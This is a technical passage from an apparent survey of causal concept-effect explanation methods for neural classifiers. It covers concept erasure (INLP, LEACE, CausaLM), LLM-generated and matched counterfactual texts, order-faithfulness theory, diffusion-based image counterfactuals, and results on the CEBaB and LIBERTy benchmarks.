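Each round of INLP removes one dimension. To remove gender, Ravfogel and colleagues applied 35 rounds to word vectors, the lists of numbers that represent single words. A linear classifier's accuracy at separating male-biased from female-biased words fell from 100% to 49.3%, but a small neural network could still separate them with 85.0% accuracy. INLP is designed to block only linear classifiers, so a nonlinear g may still use what remains of the concept.

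### LEACE: the smallest linear erasure

INLP probably doesn't need thirty-five rounds. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) compared it with a single projection that removes the difference between the groups' average vectors. The single projection hid gender from linear classifiers about as well and changed the similarities between other words less.

*LEACE* (2023) explains why one step can be enough. It proves that if the average representation is the same for every value of the concept, no linear predictor of the concept can achieve a lower average loss than the best constant predictor under any convex loss function. The converse also holds. Convex losses include the ones usually used to train classifiers. For the inputs that share a concept value, a linear predictor's average loss is at least its loss at their average representation. If that average is the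 same for every value, the predictor can do no better than give every input the same output.

Many transformations make the averages equal. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is the one that changes the representation least in mean square, among those that multiply z by a matrix and add a constant:

r(z) = z − W⁺PW(z − μ)

Here μ is the average representation. W rescales the centred representation so that its directions are uncorrelated and have equal variance. P keeps only the part correlated with the concept, and W⁺ reverses the rescaling. Subtracting the result from z removes that part. For a concept with two values, this removes at most one direction (*Erasing the Wrong Thing*, 2026).

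Erasure is harder when concepts are correlated. In this example, the invented classifier's score is again twice the decor number, but food and decor now agree in 80% of reviews. The table shows the result of using each method to erase food from a review with good food and good decor, represented by (1, 1).

| Method | Representation afterwards | Score | Estimated effect of erasing food | Mean squared change over all reviews |
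|---|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | (1, 1) | 2 | – | 0 |
| INLP, two rounds | (0, 0) | 0 | −2 | 2 |
| Single projection | (−0.18, 0.29) | 0.59 | −1.41 | 1.53 |
| LEACE | (0, 0.4) | 0.8 | −1.2 | 1.36 |

The correct effect is zero because the classifier does not use food. All three methods estimate a large effect because decor helps predict food, so erasing information about food also damages the decor number. INLP removes the food number in its first round and the decor number in its second. LEACE does the least damage, but its estimate is still far from zero. If food and decor were uncorrelated, LEACE would leave decor unchanged and correctly estimate an effect of zero.

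*Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) distinguishes concept-erasure methods that use covariances, such as LEACE, from those that train predictors, such as INLP. SPLINCE, another covariance-based method, also preserves the covariance between the representation and the task's label, which should limit the damage to information needed for the task.

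A concept can also remain predictable when the group averages are equal. After LEACE, the decor number in this example is 0.4 or −1.6 if the food was good, and −0.4 or 1.6 if it was bad. Both groups average zero, but guessing "good food" whenever the number is positive would be right 80% of the time. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* makes a similar point about rankings, which can remain informative after the averages are equal.

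A concept can also remain detectable within subgroups after removal. Suppose one number in a CV's representation is +1 for female nurses and male surgeons and −1 for male nurses and female surgeons, and the four groups are equally large. The number averages zero for both women and men, so LEACE changes nothing. But among nurses alone, a classifier can predict gender perfectly from the number. Ravfogel and colleagues address this by training each round's classifier on people from a single, randomly chosen profession.

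### CausaLM: retraining with control concepts

To obtain a representation without the concept, CausaLM adds further tasks to the training of the language model, as Abraham and colleagues describe. One is adversarial: a classifier learns to predict food from the representation, while training changes the representation to make that classifier fail. Another task preserves information about a control concept, such as ambiance, that might otherwise disappear along with food. A new final classifier g′ then learns the original task from the new representation h′, and the estimated effect is

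g′(h′(x)) − g(h(x))

A control concept could reduce the error in the table above by preserving the decor number. But preserving decor conflicts with removing food when the two are correlated. If decor predicts food 80% of the time, a representation that fully preserves decor can't completely hide food. Abraham and colleagues controlled only for the concept most correlated with the one they were removing.

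Retraining creates another problem because the estimate compares two different classifiers. Suppose the original classifier relies only on food. Without access to food, g′ may learn to rely on decor and make similar predictions for reviews where food and decor agree. The estimated effect of food for those reviews would be close to zero, even though the original predictions depended entirely on it. INLP and LEACE avoid this problem if the user keeps the original g.

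### Removal and replacement

INLP, LEACE and CausaLM can estimate only the effect of removing a concept, because they calculate the altered representation from the input alone and don't take a target value c′. BERT's rating falls by 1.90 stars on average when the food changes from good to bad, and a perfect estimate of the effect of removing praise for the food would account for only 0.82 of those stars.

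Erasure may not correspond to "unknown" either. LEACE replaces the part it removes with that part's average. Suppose a representation is a single number, +1 for good food and −1 for bad, and 80% of reviews praise the food. The average is 0.6, so after erasure g receives 0.6 for every review, as if the food were always fairly good. INLP sets the number to 0 instead, and what 0 means depends on how the network encodes food.

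To imitate a change to bad food, a method has to replace what it removes with something else. One option is to move the representation along a concept direction, as in steering, but the user then has to choose how far. Wu and colleagues tuned this distance separately for each concept and found that larger steps made the model worse at following instructions. If moving twice as far as removal does also doubled the effect, it would lower BERT's rating by 1.64 stars, which is 0.26 too little.

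The hidden-state version of Causal Proxy Models instead copies in numbers from a review that has the target value. Rountree and colleagues generate the replacement with a second model, which they train to produce plausible vectors for a concept, given the input and whether the concept is present. To simulate a change in a concept, they flip its label, draw a new vector and leave the other concepts' vectors unchanged. For the aircraft, this could mean replacing the near-zero vector for an absent "climb" with one that suits a climb in the same situation.

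This method explains a new model built on top of the original network, and that model's training affects the answers. The training penalises any change in output when an absent concept becomes present, so the estimated effect of adding "climb" should be small partly by design. Keeping the other vectors fixed can also create impossible combinations of concepts. In the aircraft data, "climb" and "dive" never occur together, but adding "climb" while the aircraft is diving produces a representation that contains both.

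## Counterfactual inputs and the control of other concepts

An explainer can also change the input and let the explained model compute the internal representation. The estimated effect is f(x̃) − f(x), where x̃ is an approximate counterfactual input. Errors in x̃ are easier to spot than errors in a representation, because anyone can read the new text and notice, for example, that the praise for the decor is missing.

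An LLM can write x̃, or a search can find a real text to use instead. Neither approach depends on the explained model, so the same counterfactuals can be used to explain any number of models. But both require deciding which other concepts should stay the same, and the meaning of the result depends on that decision.

### Rewriting with a language model

Gat and colleagues put their causal assumptions into the prompt. The prompt names the concept to change, its new value and the concepts to keep. For example, when the LLM edits a restaurant review to make the opinion of the service positive, it must keep the opinions of the food, ambiance and noise. The prompt can also list concepts that the change might affect, which the LLM is then allowed to alter.

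The comparison covered ChatGPT with instructions alone, ChatGPT with three worked examples, and T5, a much smaller language model trained on reviews edited by people. T5 gave the most accurate explanations, but someone first has to collect the edited reviews. Explaining 100 predictions with ChatGPT took about four minutes. Using ChatGPT also means sending the texts to an outside company, which may rule it out for medical records or CVs.

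### Which concepts to hold fixed

In Gat and colleagues' medical example, one disease can cause both a cough and a loss of taste. A milder cough does not restore a patient's sense of taste. If the LLM restored it when rewriting the text to make the cough milder, the measured effect would combine both symptoms, so Gat and colleagues prompt the LLM to keep the loss of taste. Holding confounding concepts fixed in this way removes a bias, but holding a mediator fixed, such as a sore throat caused by the cough, means measuring the direct effect instead of the total effect.

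A collider, which is a factor that both the concept and the outcome influence, should not be held fixed for either purpose. Suppose a company interviews applicants who have either a high grade from its CV model or a personal recommendation. Everyone interviewed without a recommendation has a high grade, so comparing only interviewed applicants will make a recommendation seem to lower the grade, even if the model ignores recommendations.

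The CV dataset of Toker and colleagues is a useful case for mediators. In their causal graph, gender influences the quality of an applicant only through factors such as education and work experience. The numbers in the following example are invented. A model gives a CV the probability

f = 0.2 + 0.1E + 0.05W

of being "qualified". E is 0 for a school certificate, 1 for a bachelor's degree and 2 for a master's, and W is years of work experience. The model ignores names, pronouns and every other sign of gender. A male applicant has a bachelor's degree and eight years of experience. According to the causal model, the same applicant born a woman would have had a master's degree and four years of experience.

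| Held fixed when gender changes | Education | Experience | Probability | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change (original CV) | Bachelor's | 8 years | 0.70 | – |
| Education and experience | Bachelor's | 8 years | 0.70 | 0 |
| Neither | Master's | 4 years | 0.60 | −0.10 |
| Education only | Bachelor's | 4 years | 0.50 | −0.20 |
| Experience only | Master's | 8 years | 0.80 | +0.10 |

The direct effect of gender is zero and the total effect is −0.10, and both correctly describe the same model. The total effect is the sum of a loss of 0.20 through experience and a gain of 0.10 through education. They can be summed only because the model adds the two contributions. If the woman had lost two years of experience instead of four, the two paths would have cancelled and the total effect would have been zero.

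Changing only the name on an application measures a direct effect. *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals* (Shukla, 2025) describes a study in which science faculty received applications for a laboratory manager position that differed only in the name, "John" or "Jennifer", and favoured John. The same test on the invented CV model would show no direct effect.

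A concept's role depends on the question. If the user asks about the effect of experience, gender becomes a confounder, because it influences both experience and education. Suppose every man in a set of CVs has a bachelor's degree and eight years of experience, and every woman has a master's and four years. The CVs with more experience then score only 0.10 higher on average, although the model adds 0.20 for four more years. Comparing CVs with the same gender or degree would correct this error, but in this set those CVs also have the same experience. An LLM could write the missing CV, with a master's degree and eight years of experience.

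Total effects are harder for an LLM because it has to predict how the mediators would respond. When Gat and colleagues told GPT-4 that a milder cough might also affect the sore throat, one rewrite left the throat almost as painful as before and another made it much better. Averaging several rewrites helps only if the throat improves as often in them as it would in real patients. Gat and colleagues suggest that reweighting the rewrites could correct for this. If the throat would improve in 30% of real cases, for example, the rewrites in which it improves should have a total weight of 0.3, however many the LLM produces.

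Toker and colleagues compared four prompts on the CV dataset, where the correct answer is the total effect:

- **Only change:** name the concept change and nothing else.
- **Fix all:** keep every other concept.
- **Fix confounders:** keep the concepts that influence the one being changed.
- **Mediators and confounders:** keep the confounders and mention the mediators without fixing them.

They call the last prompt the best and use it in their main experiments, but "fix all" had a lower average error in their results, 0.54 against 0.57. Naming only the change gave the largest error, 0.59. So "fix all", which should have produced direct effects, came slightly closer to the total effects than the prompt designed for them. This may be because the LLM's guesses about education and experience differed from the dataset's equations, so leaving these concepts alone caused less error than changing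 them wrongly. The differences are small and come from one dataset and three explained models.

### Learning which texts match

Approx chooses its matching reviews by their predicted concept labels. Gat and colleagues instead train an encoder φ, a network that turns each text into a vector, so that good matches have similar vectors. The match for a review x is

m(x) = the candidate x′ with C = c′ that has the highest s(φ(x), φ(x′))

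where s is cosine similarity. The encoder learns from four sets of texts. The table shows examples for the lobster review when the concept change is from bad service to good.

| Set | How it is made | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactuals | An LLM changes only the service | "Excellent lobster and decor, and friendly waiter." |
| Matches | Real reviews with good service and the same values for the other concepts | "A cozy atmosphere with great pizza and service." |
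| Misspecified counterfactuals | An LLM changes the wrong concept | "Excellent lobster and rude waiter." |
| Misspecified matches | Real reviews in which other concepts differ | "Too expensive for a loud chaos with bland food." |

The misspecified counterfactual is the easiest of these to mistake for a good one. It shares most of its words with the original, so it would score highly on an ordinary similarity measure, but it omits the decor and still mentions the rude waiter.

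Building the sets requires a classifier for each concept. The classifiers divide the real reviews into matches and misspecified matches, and they also reject LLM rewrites in which another concept seems to have changed. At each training step, Gat and colleagues draw one text from each set. For a better text x₊ and a worse text x₋, the contrastive loss is

L = −log[ exp(s₊/τ) / (exp(s₊/τ) + exp(s₋/τ)) ]

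Here s₊ and s₋ are the similarities of the better and the worse text to x, and the temperature τ controls how strongly differences in similarity affect the loss. With τ = 0.1, s₊ = 0.9 and s₋ = 0.5, the loss is about 0.02. If the two similarities are swapped, the loss is about 4.02. Training therefore pushes the encoder to put the better text closer to x.

The full objective sums one such loss for each of the six pairs formed by the four sets. This trains the encoder to rank counterfactuals first, then matches, then misspecified counterfactuals, and misspecified matches last. The search should find something close to a true counterfactual if the collection contains one, and otherwise a review with the right concept values. Because LLM rewrites keep most of the original wording, the encoder can also learn to rank matches of similar style and length higher.

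Removing parts of this objective made no significant difference when the candidates were ordinary reviews, but it did when Gat and colleagues added counterfactuals to them. With human-edited counterfactuals added, the average distance from the true effect was 0.13 for the full method and 0.26 for an encoder trained without LLM counterfactuals. With misspecified counterfactuals added, the distance was 0.70 for the full method and 0.83 for an encoder trained without examples of them. The original collection held only about 730 reviews, so near-counterfactuals were probably rare. The full objective may add little with a collection of this size, while a much larger one could contain more of the near-counterfactuals that the objective was designed for.

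The encoder performed as well when trained on concept labels from ChatGPT as when trained on labels from people.

### Using several counterfactuals at once

A single match may differ from the original review in ways that have nothing to do with the concept. Averaging over K matches reduces this error:

estimated effect = (1/K) Σ f(x̃ᵢ) − f(x)

Suppose each match has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.2, and all matches share a systematic error of 0.1. The typical error of the average over K matches is then √(0.1² + 0.2²/K). This is 0.22 for one match and 0.12 for ten, but it can never fall below 0.1 because averaging more matches does not reduce the shared error.

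Each additional match is also less similar to the original than the previous ones. For one of the classifiers that Gat and colleagues explained, the error fell up to about 20 matches and then rose. With 100 matches, it was as high as with one. They used ten matches in their main experiments, where averaging improved every method they tested, including the LLM-generated counterfactuals.

### Order-faithfulness

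An explanation can be useful without giving the exact size of an effect. Someone choosing between hiring models may only need to know whether gender matters more than experience. Gat and colleagues call an explainer S order-faithful if, for any two concept changes, it ranks them in the same order as their average concept effects:

E[S(C₁)] > E[S(C₂)] exactly when CaCE(C₁) > CaCE(C₂)

The expectation on the left is over the datasets that one might have collected. BERT's average effects for good food and good service were 1.90 and 1.42 stars. An explainer with expected estimates of 0.9 and 0.3 passes for this pair. One with expected estimates of 1.45 and 1.50 fails because it reverses the order, although its estimates are closer to BERT's effects. Gat and colleagues consider order-faithfulness necessary for faithfulness. It is not sufficient, because an explainer could overstate every effect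 tenfold and still pass.

Their theorem has two parts. The positive part concerns approximate counterfactuals, which they define by the condition

f(x̃) = f(true counterfactual) + ε, with E[ε] = 0

The errors cancel out when averaged over many inputs, so the mean of f(x̃) equals the mean output under the intervention. The expected explanation is then the average concept effect, so the ranking must be right.

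The negative part concerns non-causal methods, which Gat and colleagues define as functions of the observed texts, the model's outputs and the concept's values. CONEXP, one such method, gave food an effect of 0.20 for the invented classifier that uses only decor. Suppose the classifier now also adds 0.10 to its output for good service, which is unrelated to food and decor. CONEXP will correctly report 0.10 for service but rank food above it, even though food's true effect is zero.

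Gat and colleagues prove that every non-causal method can fail like this. Suppose such a method correctly ranks C₁ above C₂, and let d be the difference between their effects. Now add a hidden factor C₀ that influences C₁ and equals 0 exactly when C₁ naturally has its current value c₁. A new model is

f*(x) = f(x) + 2d·[C₁ = c₁] − 2d·[C₀ = 0]

where a bracket is 1 if the statement in it is true and 0 otherwise. In the observed data, the brackets always agree, so f* and f give the same outputs and the method must give both models the same explanation. But an intervention changes C₁ without changing C₀. Moving C₁ away from c₁ now costs an extra 2d, which leaves its effect d below that of C₂. The correct ranking has reversed and the explanation has not. In the published proof, the two added terms have the opposite signs, which would increase the effect of C₁ instead of lowering it. Swapping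 the signs repairs the argument.

### Which premises fail in practice

C₀ affects the output of the model f* without appearing in the text, whereas an ordinary classifier can respond only to the text it receives. Gat and colleagues suggest that C₀ could alter the text on its way to the model without the explainer seeing the change, but this would be unusual. The CONEXP example shows that simpler non-causal methods fail for ordinary classifiers too. The theorem doesn't establish how badly a careful method can fail when the model receives no information that the explainer lacks.

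The negative part of the proof also does not apply to every method that people might call non-causal. TCAV uses gradients and INLP alters representations, so neither depends only on observed inputs and outputs. The proof is therefore not evidence against TCAV, although TCAV's mistake with the coloured bars is.

Matching, however, can fit both definitions. It is non-causal by Gat and colleagues' definition because it estimates effects from observed texts, outputs and concept values. It also counts as an approximate counterfactual method if its errors average to zero. The guarantee therefore comes from this assumption about errors rather than from the search for counterfactuals.

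That assumption is the most likely to fail. An LLM may exaggerate whenever it turns praise into criticism, or shorten every review it edits. Such errors go in the same direction, so they do not cancel out. Toker and colleagues suggest that LLMs edit a text much as a human editor would, and the result may differ from the text that the real process would have produced if the concept had been different. They offer this as the reason LLM-generated counterfactuals did worse than matching on their datasets.

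A biased method can still rank effects correctly. If the average errors for two concept changes are b₁ and b₂, the difference between the expected explanations is

(CaCE₁ − CaCE₂) + (b₁ − b₂)

Equal errors in the estimated effects of two concepts don't change their order, and unequal errors reverse it only if they differ by more than the true effects do. The effects of food and service on BERT's output differ by 0.48 stars, so an LLM whose edits understate the effect of food by half a star but are right about service would narrowly reverse their order. A much smaller bias is enough when two concepts have nearly equal effects.

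The approach also needs a causal graph, normally from an expert in the field. The effect must be identifiable, meaning that the graph and the data together determine it, and a hidden confounder can prevent this. Shukla considers it rarely feasible to list every relevant mediator in complex real-world settings and warns that the estimates are sensitive to mistakes in the graph. Bjøru and colleagues' framework also requires that whatever the listed concepts leave out be independent of them. Review length would violate this if diners who had bad service tended to write more.

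Even a correct graph may not be enough to calculate a total effect. In the CV example, the graph shows that gender influences experience, but the calculation also requires the number of years. Bjøru and colleagues point out that no amount of data can fully reveal the equations that describe such influences, and they propose calculating a range when several versions are possible. If the woman in the example would have lost between two and five years of experience, the total effect lies between 0 and −0.15. The direct effect is zero in every case because it does not depend on how the mediators respond.

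### Searching for a different decision

A common way to search for a contrastive explanation is to minimise

λ · loss(f(x′), y′) + D(x′, x)

where y′ is the desired class. The loss measures how far the prediction for x′ is from y′, D measures the distance from the original input, and λ sets the balance between them.

Suppose the company in the CV example accepts applicants who score at least 0.65. The man scores 0.70 and is accepted. Had he been a woman, he would have scored 0.60 and been rejected. The smallest change that would get the woman accepted is one more year of experience. This explanation is correct and might help her, but it doesn't mention gender, even though the total effect of gender changed the decision. A contrastive explanation only describes how an applicant could cross the boundary from her current position, so it leaves out how she came to be there.

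For images, such a search easily ends at an adversarial example that looks no different from the original. Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models*, guide the change with concepts. Their method, C-VCE, uses a diffusion model, a network that generates images by removing noise step by step. Inside this network is a concept bottleneck that predicts attributes such as smiling, and the user can overwrite its predictions. An edit works as follows:

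1. C-VCE compresses the photograph and adds noise to it, which erases some of the detail.
2. At each step, the network predicts the noise twice, once with the target concept values, c′, and once with the values that it infers itself. C-VCE exaggerates the difference by using (1 + w)·ε(c′) − w·ε(inferred), where ε is the predicted noise and w is 3 in the main experiments.
3. The gradient of a classifier marks the areas that matter most for the target concept. C-VCE applies the edit only there. Everywhere else, it removes the noise that separates the image from the original.
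4. The process repeats until no noise is left.

Oueslati and colleagues tested C-VCE on photographs of celebrities and compared it with L-DVCE, which steers a diffusion model with a separate classifier. When adding a smile, C-VCE changed the pixels 31% less on average than L-DVCE. A separate classifier detected the new attribute in 97.9% of C-VCE's images and 99.8% of L-DVCE's. A face detector failed on 2.4% of C-VCE's images and 3.8% of L-DVCE's, which sometimes had glowing teeth.

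In this test, the user asks for a smile and the classifier checks for one, so the concept and the decision are the same. The result shows what a convincing edit looks like, but it does not measure how much smiling affects another decision, such as whether a face is attractive. To measure that, someone would have to run an attractiveness classifier on both the original and the edited photograph, as with any counterfactual input.

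C-VCE also does not reliably change one concept at a time. When the researchers tried to add beards to women, the classifier detected a beard in only 1.3% of C-VCE's images, compared with 74.8% of L-DVCE's. Bearded women are rare in the training photographs, so C-VCE mostly left the faces as they were. To make a woman male, it removed her makeup but kept her long hair, because the training data include men with long hair. Shukla lists the same link between gender and makeup as a weakness of generated counterfactuals in general. Oueslati and colleagues present staying close to the training data as an advantage, and it does make the images more realistic. But an auditor who wants to know whether a classifier responds to gender or to makeup needs images in which only one of them changes.

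Bjøru and colleagues combine contrastive explanations with a causal model. Their explanations have the form "the decision would have been y′ with probability p if these concepts had had these values", and the causal model determines which other concepts change as a result. They measure closeness by the number of concepts that the user changes directly, and suggest setting a minimum for p. For one photograph of a man whom a classifier had labelled young, adding glasses did not change the label but making his hair grey did. They have not yet built a search for the best explanation, so the user has to choose which changes to test.

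### Comparing contrastive explanations

Most contrastive methods work on tables of data, where each column already has a name. Furman, Lenkiewicz and colleagues (2026), in *CEL*, compared 14 of them using the same 18 datasets, data splits and predictive models. Earlier studies had varied these conditions, which made their rankings hard to compare. The benchmark uses four main measures:

- **Validity:** how often the prediction changes to the desired one.
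- **Proximity:** how far the new input is from the original.
- **Sparsity:** what fraction of the features changed.
- **Plausibility:** how probable the new input is under a model of the data.

No method was best on all four measures. Among the methods that explain single predictions, CCHVAE and PPCEF almost always achieved the desired prediction and produced plausible inputs. CADEX found inputs closer to the originals, but they were less plausible. DiCE changed the fewest features. Average running time ranged from 12 seconds for CCHVAE to 474 seconds for CEGP. AReS, which looks for one rule that works for everybody, changed the decision for only 17% of people in a census dataset.

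Proximity depends on the choice of units. An applicant with a bachelor's degree and six years of experience scores 0.60, and would be accepted with either a master's degree or one more year of experience. Each change affects one feature. Furman and colleagues rescale numerical features to run from 0 to 1. If experience ranges from 0 to 40 years and education from 0 to 2, the extra year is a distance of 0.025 and the degree a distance of 0.5. The extra year is 20 times closer, but this ratio comes from the ranges of the two features and is little help in judging which change is easier for the applicant.

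Plausibility can also conflict with the control of other concepts. In the set of CVs where every woman had a master's degree and four years of experience, a CV with a master's and eight years would get a very low plausibility score, even though it is the one that separates the effect of experience from that of education.

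## What shared benchmarks found

To check an explainer's estimate of a concept's effect, researchers need a counterfactual input on which to run the explained model. Two benchmarks supply these inputs for text classifiers. For CEBaB (2022), people wrote the counterfactuals by editing restaurant reviews. For LIBERTy (January 2026), a causal model determines which concepts change, and an LLM writes the text. As explainers, LLM-generated counterfactuals were among the best on CEBaB but did worse than every matching method on LIBERTy.

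### Reviews edited by people

Abraham and colleagues started with 2,299 reviews of 1,084 restaurants from the website OpenTable. They paid crowdworkers to change what the reviews said about the food, service, ambiance or noise while keeping everything else the same. The edits brought the collection to 15,089 texts. Five workers then gave each text an overall rating from one to five stars, and at least three of them agreed on 88% of the texts.

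An edit pair is two versions of a review that differ in only one concept. The reference effect is the difference between the explained model's outputs on the two versions. The explainer receives only the first version and, if it can use them, the concept's target value and predicted labels.

The models being explained were BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and an LSTM. Their training set included only one version of each review, because with several versions the models could have learned the concept effects from the differences between them.

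The reference effects are somewhat noisy because two people asked to make the same change will write different texts. CEBaB includes 176 pairs of edits that started from the same review and had the same goal. In most pairs, the overall ratings of the two texts differ by at most one star.

### Three measures of error

Abraham and colleagues compare the estimated effect with the reference effect in three ways. The cosine error is one minus the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, so it measures only direction. The L2 error is the ordinary distance between them. The norm difference compares only their lengths. For the lobster review, whose true effect was (0.4, −0.2, −0.2), three possible estimates have these errors:

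| Estimate | Cosine | L2 | Norm difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.2, −0.1, −0.1), half the true effect | 0 | 0.245 | 0.245 |
| (−0.4, 0.2, 0.2), the opposite effect | 2 | 0.980 | 0 |
| (0, 0, 0), no effect | Undefined | 0.490 | 0.490 |

The second estimate has a perfect norm difference, although it is wrong about every class. An explainer that always reports no effect, like the third estimate, has an L2 error equal to the average size of the true effects. The published comparison does not include this useful baseline.

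### The first comparison

The next table shows the results for BERT as a classifier of ratings on a five-star scale. Lower scores are better. The random explainer subtracts one random set of class probabilities from another. The last two rows come from Wu and colleagues, who later tested their Causal Proxy Models on the same benchmark.

| Explainer | What it receives besides the review and the concept's name | L2 | Cosine | Norm difference |
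|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Nothing | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Approx | Target value, predicted labels | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.44 |
| S-Learner | Target value, predicted labels | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| CONEXP | Current and target values | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| INLP | Nothing | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| CausaLM | Nothing | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| TCAV | Nothing | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| ConceptSHAP | Nothing | 1.25 | 1.11 | 0.56 |
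| Causal Proxy Model, trained with real reviews as counterfactuals | Target value | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| Causal Proxy Model, trained with human edits | Target value | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.24 |

Abraham and colleagues considered Approx the best overall of the original seven methods, even though they had included it as a simple baseline. Its lead depends on the measure. S-Learner had a lower L2 error than Approx for all four explained models. INLP matched Approx on cosine error for BERT and RoBERTa, but its error was 1.00 for GPT-2, the same as random guessing, and 0.74 for the LSTM, against 0.64 for Approx.

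Some of the L2 errors are probably no better than those from assuming that concepts have no effect. For the LSTM, CausaLM had a cosine error of exactly 1.00 and an L2 error and norm difference of 0.76 each, as expected if it reported almost no effect for any change. The average true effect would then be about 0.76, so assuming no effect would give an L2 error of about 0.76, lower than Approx's 0.86. For BERT, TCAV's similar scores suggest an average effect of roughly 0.8, about the same as Approx's L2 error. Approx clearly beats the no-effect baseline only in the two-class version of the task, where its L2 error for BERT was 0.19 and the average effect was probably about 0.3.

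Near-zero estimates would also explain why TCAV's norm difference was good with two classes but worse than random with five, a result that puzzled Abraham and colleagues. If TCAV's estimates are near zero in both cases, its error is roughly the size of the true effects, which are larger with five classes.

TCAV's cosine error has a different cause. Suppose that changing bad food to good has the effect v and the reverse change has the effect −v. An explainer that gives the same estimate for both changes will have cosine errors of 1 − cos θ and 1 + cos θ, where θ is the angle between its estimate and v. The average is 1 for any estimate. This holds only approximately for TCAV, which calculates a separate estimate for each review, but its cosine error was between 0.99 and 1.02 for every model and every version of the task. The score is therefore a poor measure of the quality of TCAV's concept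 directions.

INLP doesn't receive the target value either, but it has an advantage over TCAV here. Removing praise from a representation lowers the predicted rating and removing criticism raises it, so INLP can get the direction right for changes between good and bad. It underestimates their size because removal is only part of the change, which fits its poor norm difference of 0.73.

### Learning from counterfactuals

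The Causal Proxy Models did better than the earlier methods on all three measures, even when trained with only real reviews as counterfactuals. More data does not explain the difference, since S-Learner's L2 error for BERT fell only from 0.74 to 0.73 when Wu and colleagues added the human edits to its training data. Unlike the earlier methods, the proxies learn directly from changes in the explained model's output. They also had the advantage of starting from that model's weights.

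Training on human edits reduced the proxy's L2 error from 0.63 to 0.45, although there were only 19,684 such pairs, about a quarter as many as the pairs of real reviews. Edits are closer to true counterfactuals because they keep most of the original text. But the training edits came from the same crowdsourcing project as the reference texts, so some of the improvement may come from learning how these workers edit, which would not help on data from another source.

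Wu and colleagues' results for GPT-3 also suggest this. They asked GPT-3 to write a counterfactual for each review and included training pairs in the prompt as examples. The L2 error for the LSTM was 0.76 when the examples were pairs of real reviews, but 0.49 when they were human edits, which was lower than the hidden-state proxy's 0.54. The human edits demonstrated small changes to a review, while a pair of unrelated reviews suggests writing something new.

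Gat and colleagues then compared generated counterfactuals with several kinds of matching. They used these methods to explain three fine-tuned classifiers and two versions of Llama 2, a general-purpose LLM that received only instructions. The table shows the three error measures averaged over these five models and 24 concept changes.

| Source of the counterfactual | Error with one | Error with ten |
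|---|---|---|
| T5, trained on human edits | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| ChatGPT with three examples | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| ChatGPT with instructions only | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Matching with their own encoder | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| Approx | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| Matching with a general sentence encoder | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| Matching with a sentence encoder fine-tuned to predict the rating | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| A random review with the target value | 0.66 | 0.54 |

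Generation does much better than matching here, even when a single counterfactual from ChatGPT is compared with the average of ten matches. The matching methods differ less from one another. Ten random reviews with the target value (0.54, where lower is better) do better than one review chosen by Approx (0.58).

Matching was weak partly because of the candidate reviews. The encoder's error was only 0.09 when the collection also contained the human-written counterfactuals, but these were the reference texts themselves, so this result doesn't show how often such a good match would exist in practice.

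The fine-tuned encoder did no better overall than random selection. For BERT, its L2 error was lower than that of a random match (0.82 against 0.96), but its cosine error was higher (0.79 against 0.62). This may be because an encoder trained to predict ratings puts reviews with similar ratings close together. When it is used to match a four-star review with one that criticizes the food, it will tend to find another four-star review, perhaps one that praises the service at length. The explained model gives the two reviews similar outputs, so the estimated effect is small and its direction is mostly accidental.

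### Texts written from a causal model

Toker and colleagues designed LIBERTy so that the counterfactuals would follow from known equations. In one of its three datasets, the explained model reads an interview with a nurse and predicts the nurse's risk of violence at work. In the disease dataset it reads a patient's post on a medical forum, and in the CV dataset it reads a job applicant's personal statement. The texts average more than 300 words. Each dataset has 1,500 texts for the explained models, about 500 for building explainers and between 932 and 1,317 counterfactual pairs for testing.

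Every concept has an equation that combines the concepts influencing it with random noise. In the disease dataset, for example, the severity of a headache is

0.7 (if the disease is migraine) + 0.4 (if it is sinusitis) + 0.3 × light sensitivity + 0.3 × nasal congestion + noise

rounded to 0 (absent), 1 (mild) or 2 (strong). Suppose a patient has migraine, strong light sensitivity and no congestion, and the noise is 0.3. The sum is 0.7 + 0.6 + 0.3 = 1.6, so the headache is strong. To find out what would have happened without the light sensitivity, one keeps the disease and the noise and recalculates. The sum is now 1.0, and the headache is mild.

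GPT-4o turns each set of values into a text, using an outline from a real forum post and a short description of an invented person. The original and the counterfactual use the same outline and description. GPT-4o runs at a temperature of zero, which removes random variation in word choice. Toker and colleagues call the results structural counterfactuals because they follow from the equations and the fixed noise. Human readers rated how likely it was that the same person had written both texts in parallel worlds, giving an average of 4.44 out of 5.

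The main error measure on LIBERTy is the mean of the three CEBaB measures. Toker and colleagues calculate the second measure, order-faithfulness, for single texts. Suppose the true effects of two concept changes are (0.4, −0.2, −0.2) and (0.1, 0, −0.1), so their difference is (0.3, −0.2, −0.1). If an explainer estimates the effects as (0.2, −0.1, −0.1) and (0.1, 0.1, −0.2), its difference is (0.1, −0.2, 0.1). Two of the three signs match those of the true difference, so the score is 0.67.

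A global version ranks whole concepts by the average size of their effects and counts how many pairs are in the right order. The last column averages this score over the three datasets.

| Method | Error | Order-faithfulness | Global order-faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching with a fine-tuned encoder | 0.34 | 0.74 | 0.84 |
| ConVecs | 0.44 | 0.69 | 0.82 |
| Approx | 0.45 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Matching with a general sentence encoder | 0.49 | 0.65 | 0.73 |
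| Matching with a pretrained DeBERTa | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| Generated counterfactuals | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.62 |
| LEACE (disease data, three models) | 0.65 | 0.46 | 0.62 |
| ConceptSHAP (three models) | – | – | 0.41 |

ConceptSHAP, which here used TCAV's concept directions, ranked concepts by importance no better than chance, which would put about half of the pairs in the right order. For a DeBERTa model that predicted diseases, the three most important symptoms were light sensitivity, facial pain and dizziness. Fine-tuned matching identified all three, LEACE and generated counterfactuals each identified two, and ConceptSHAP identified only dizziness.

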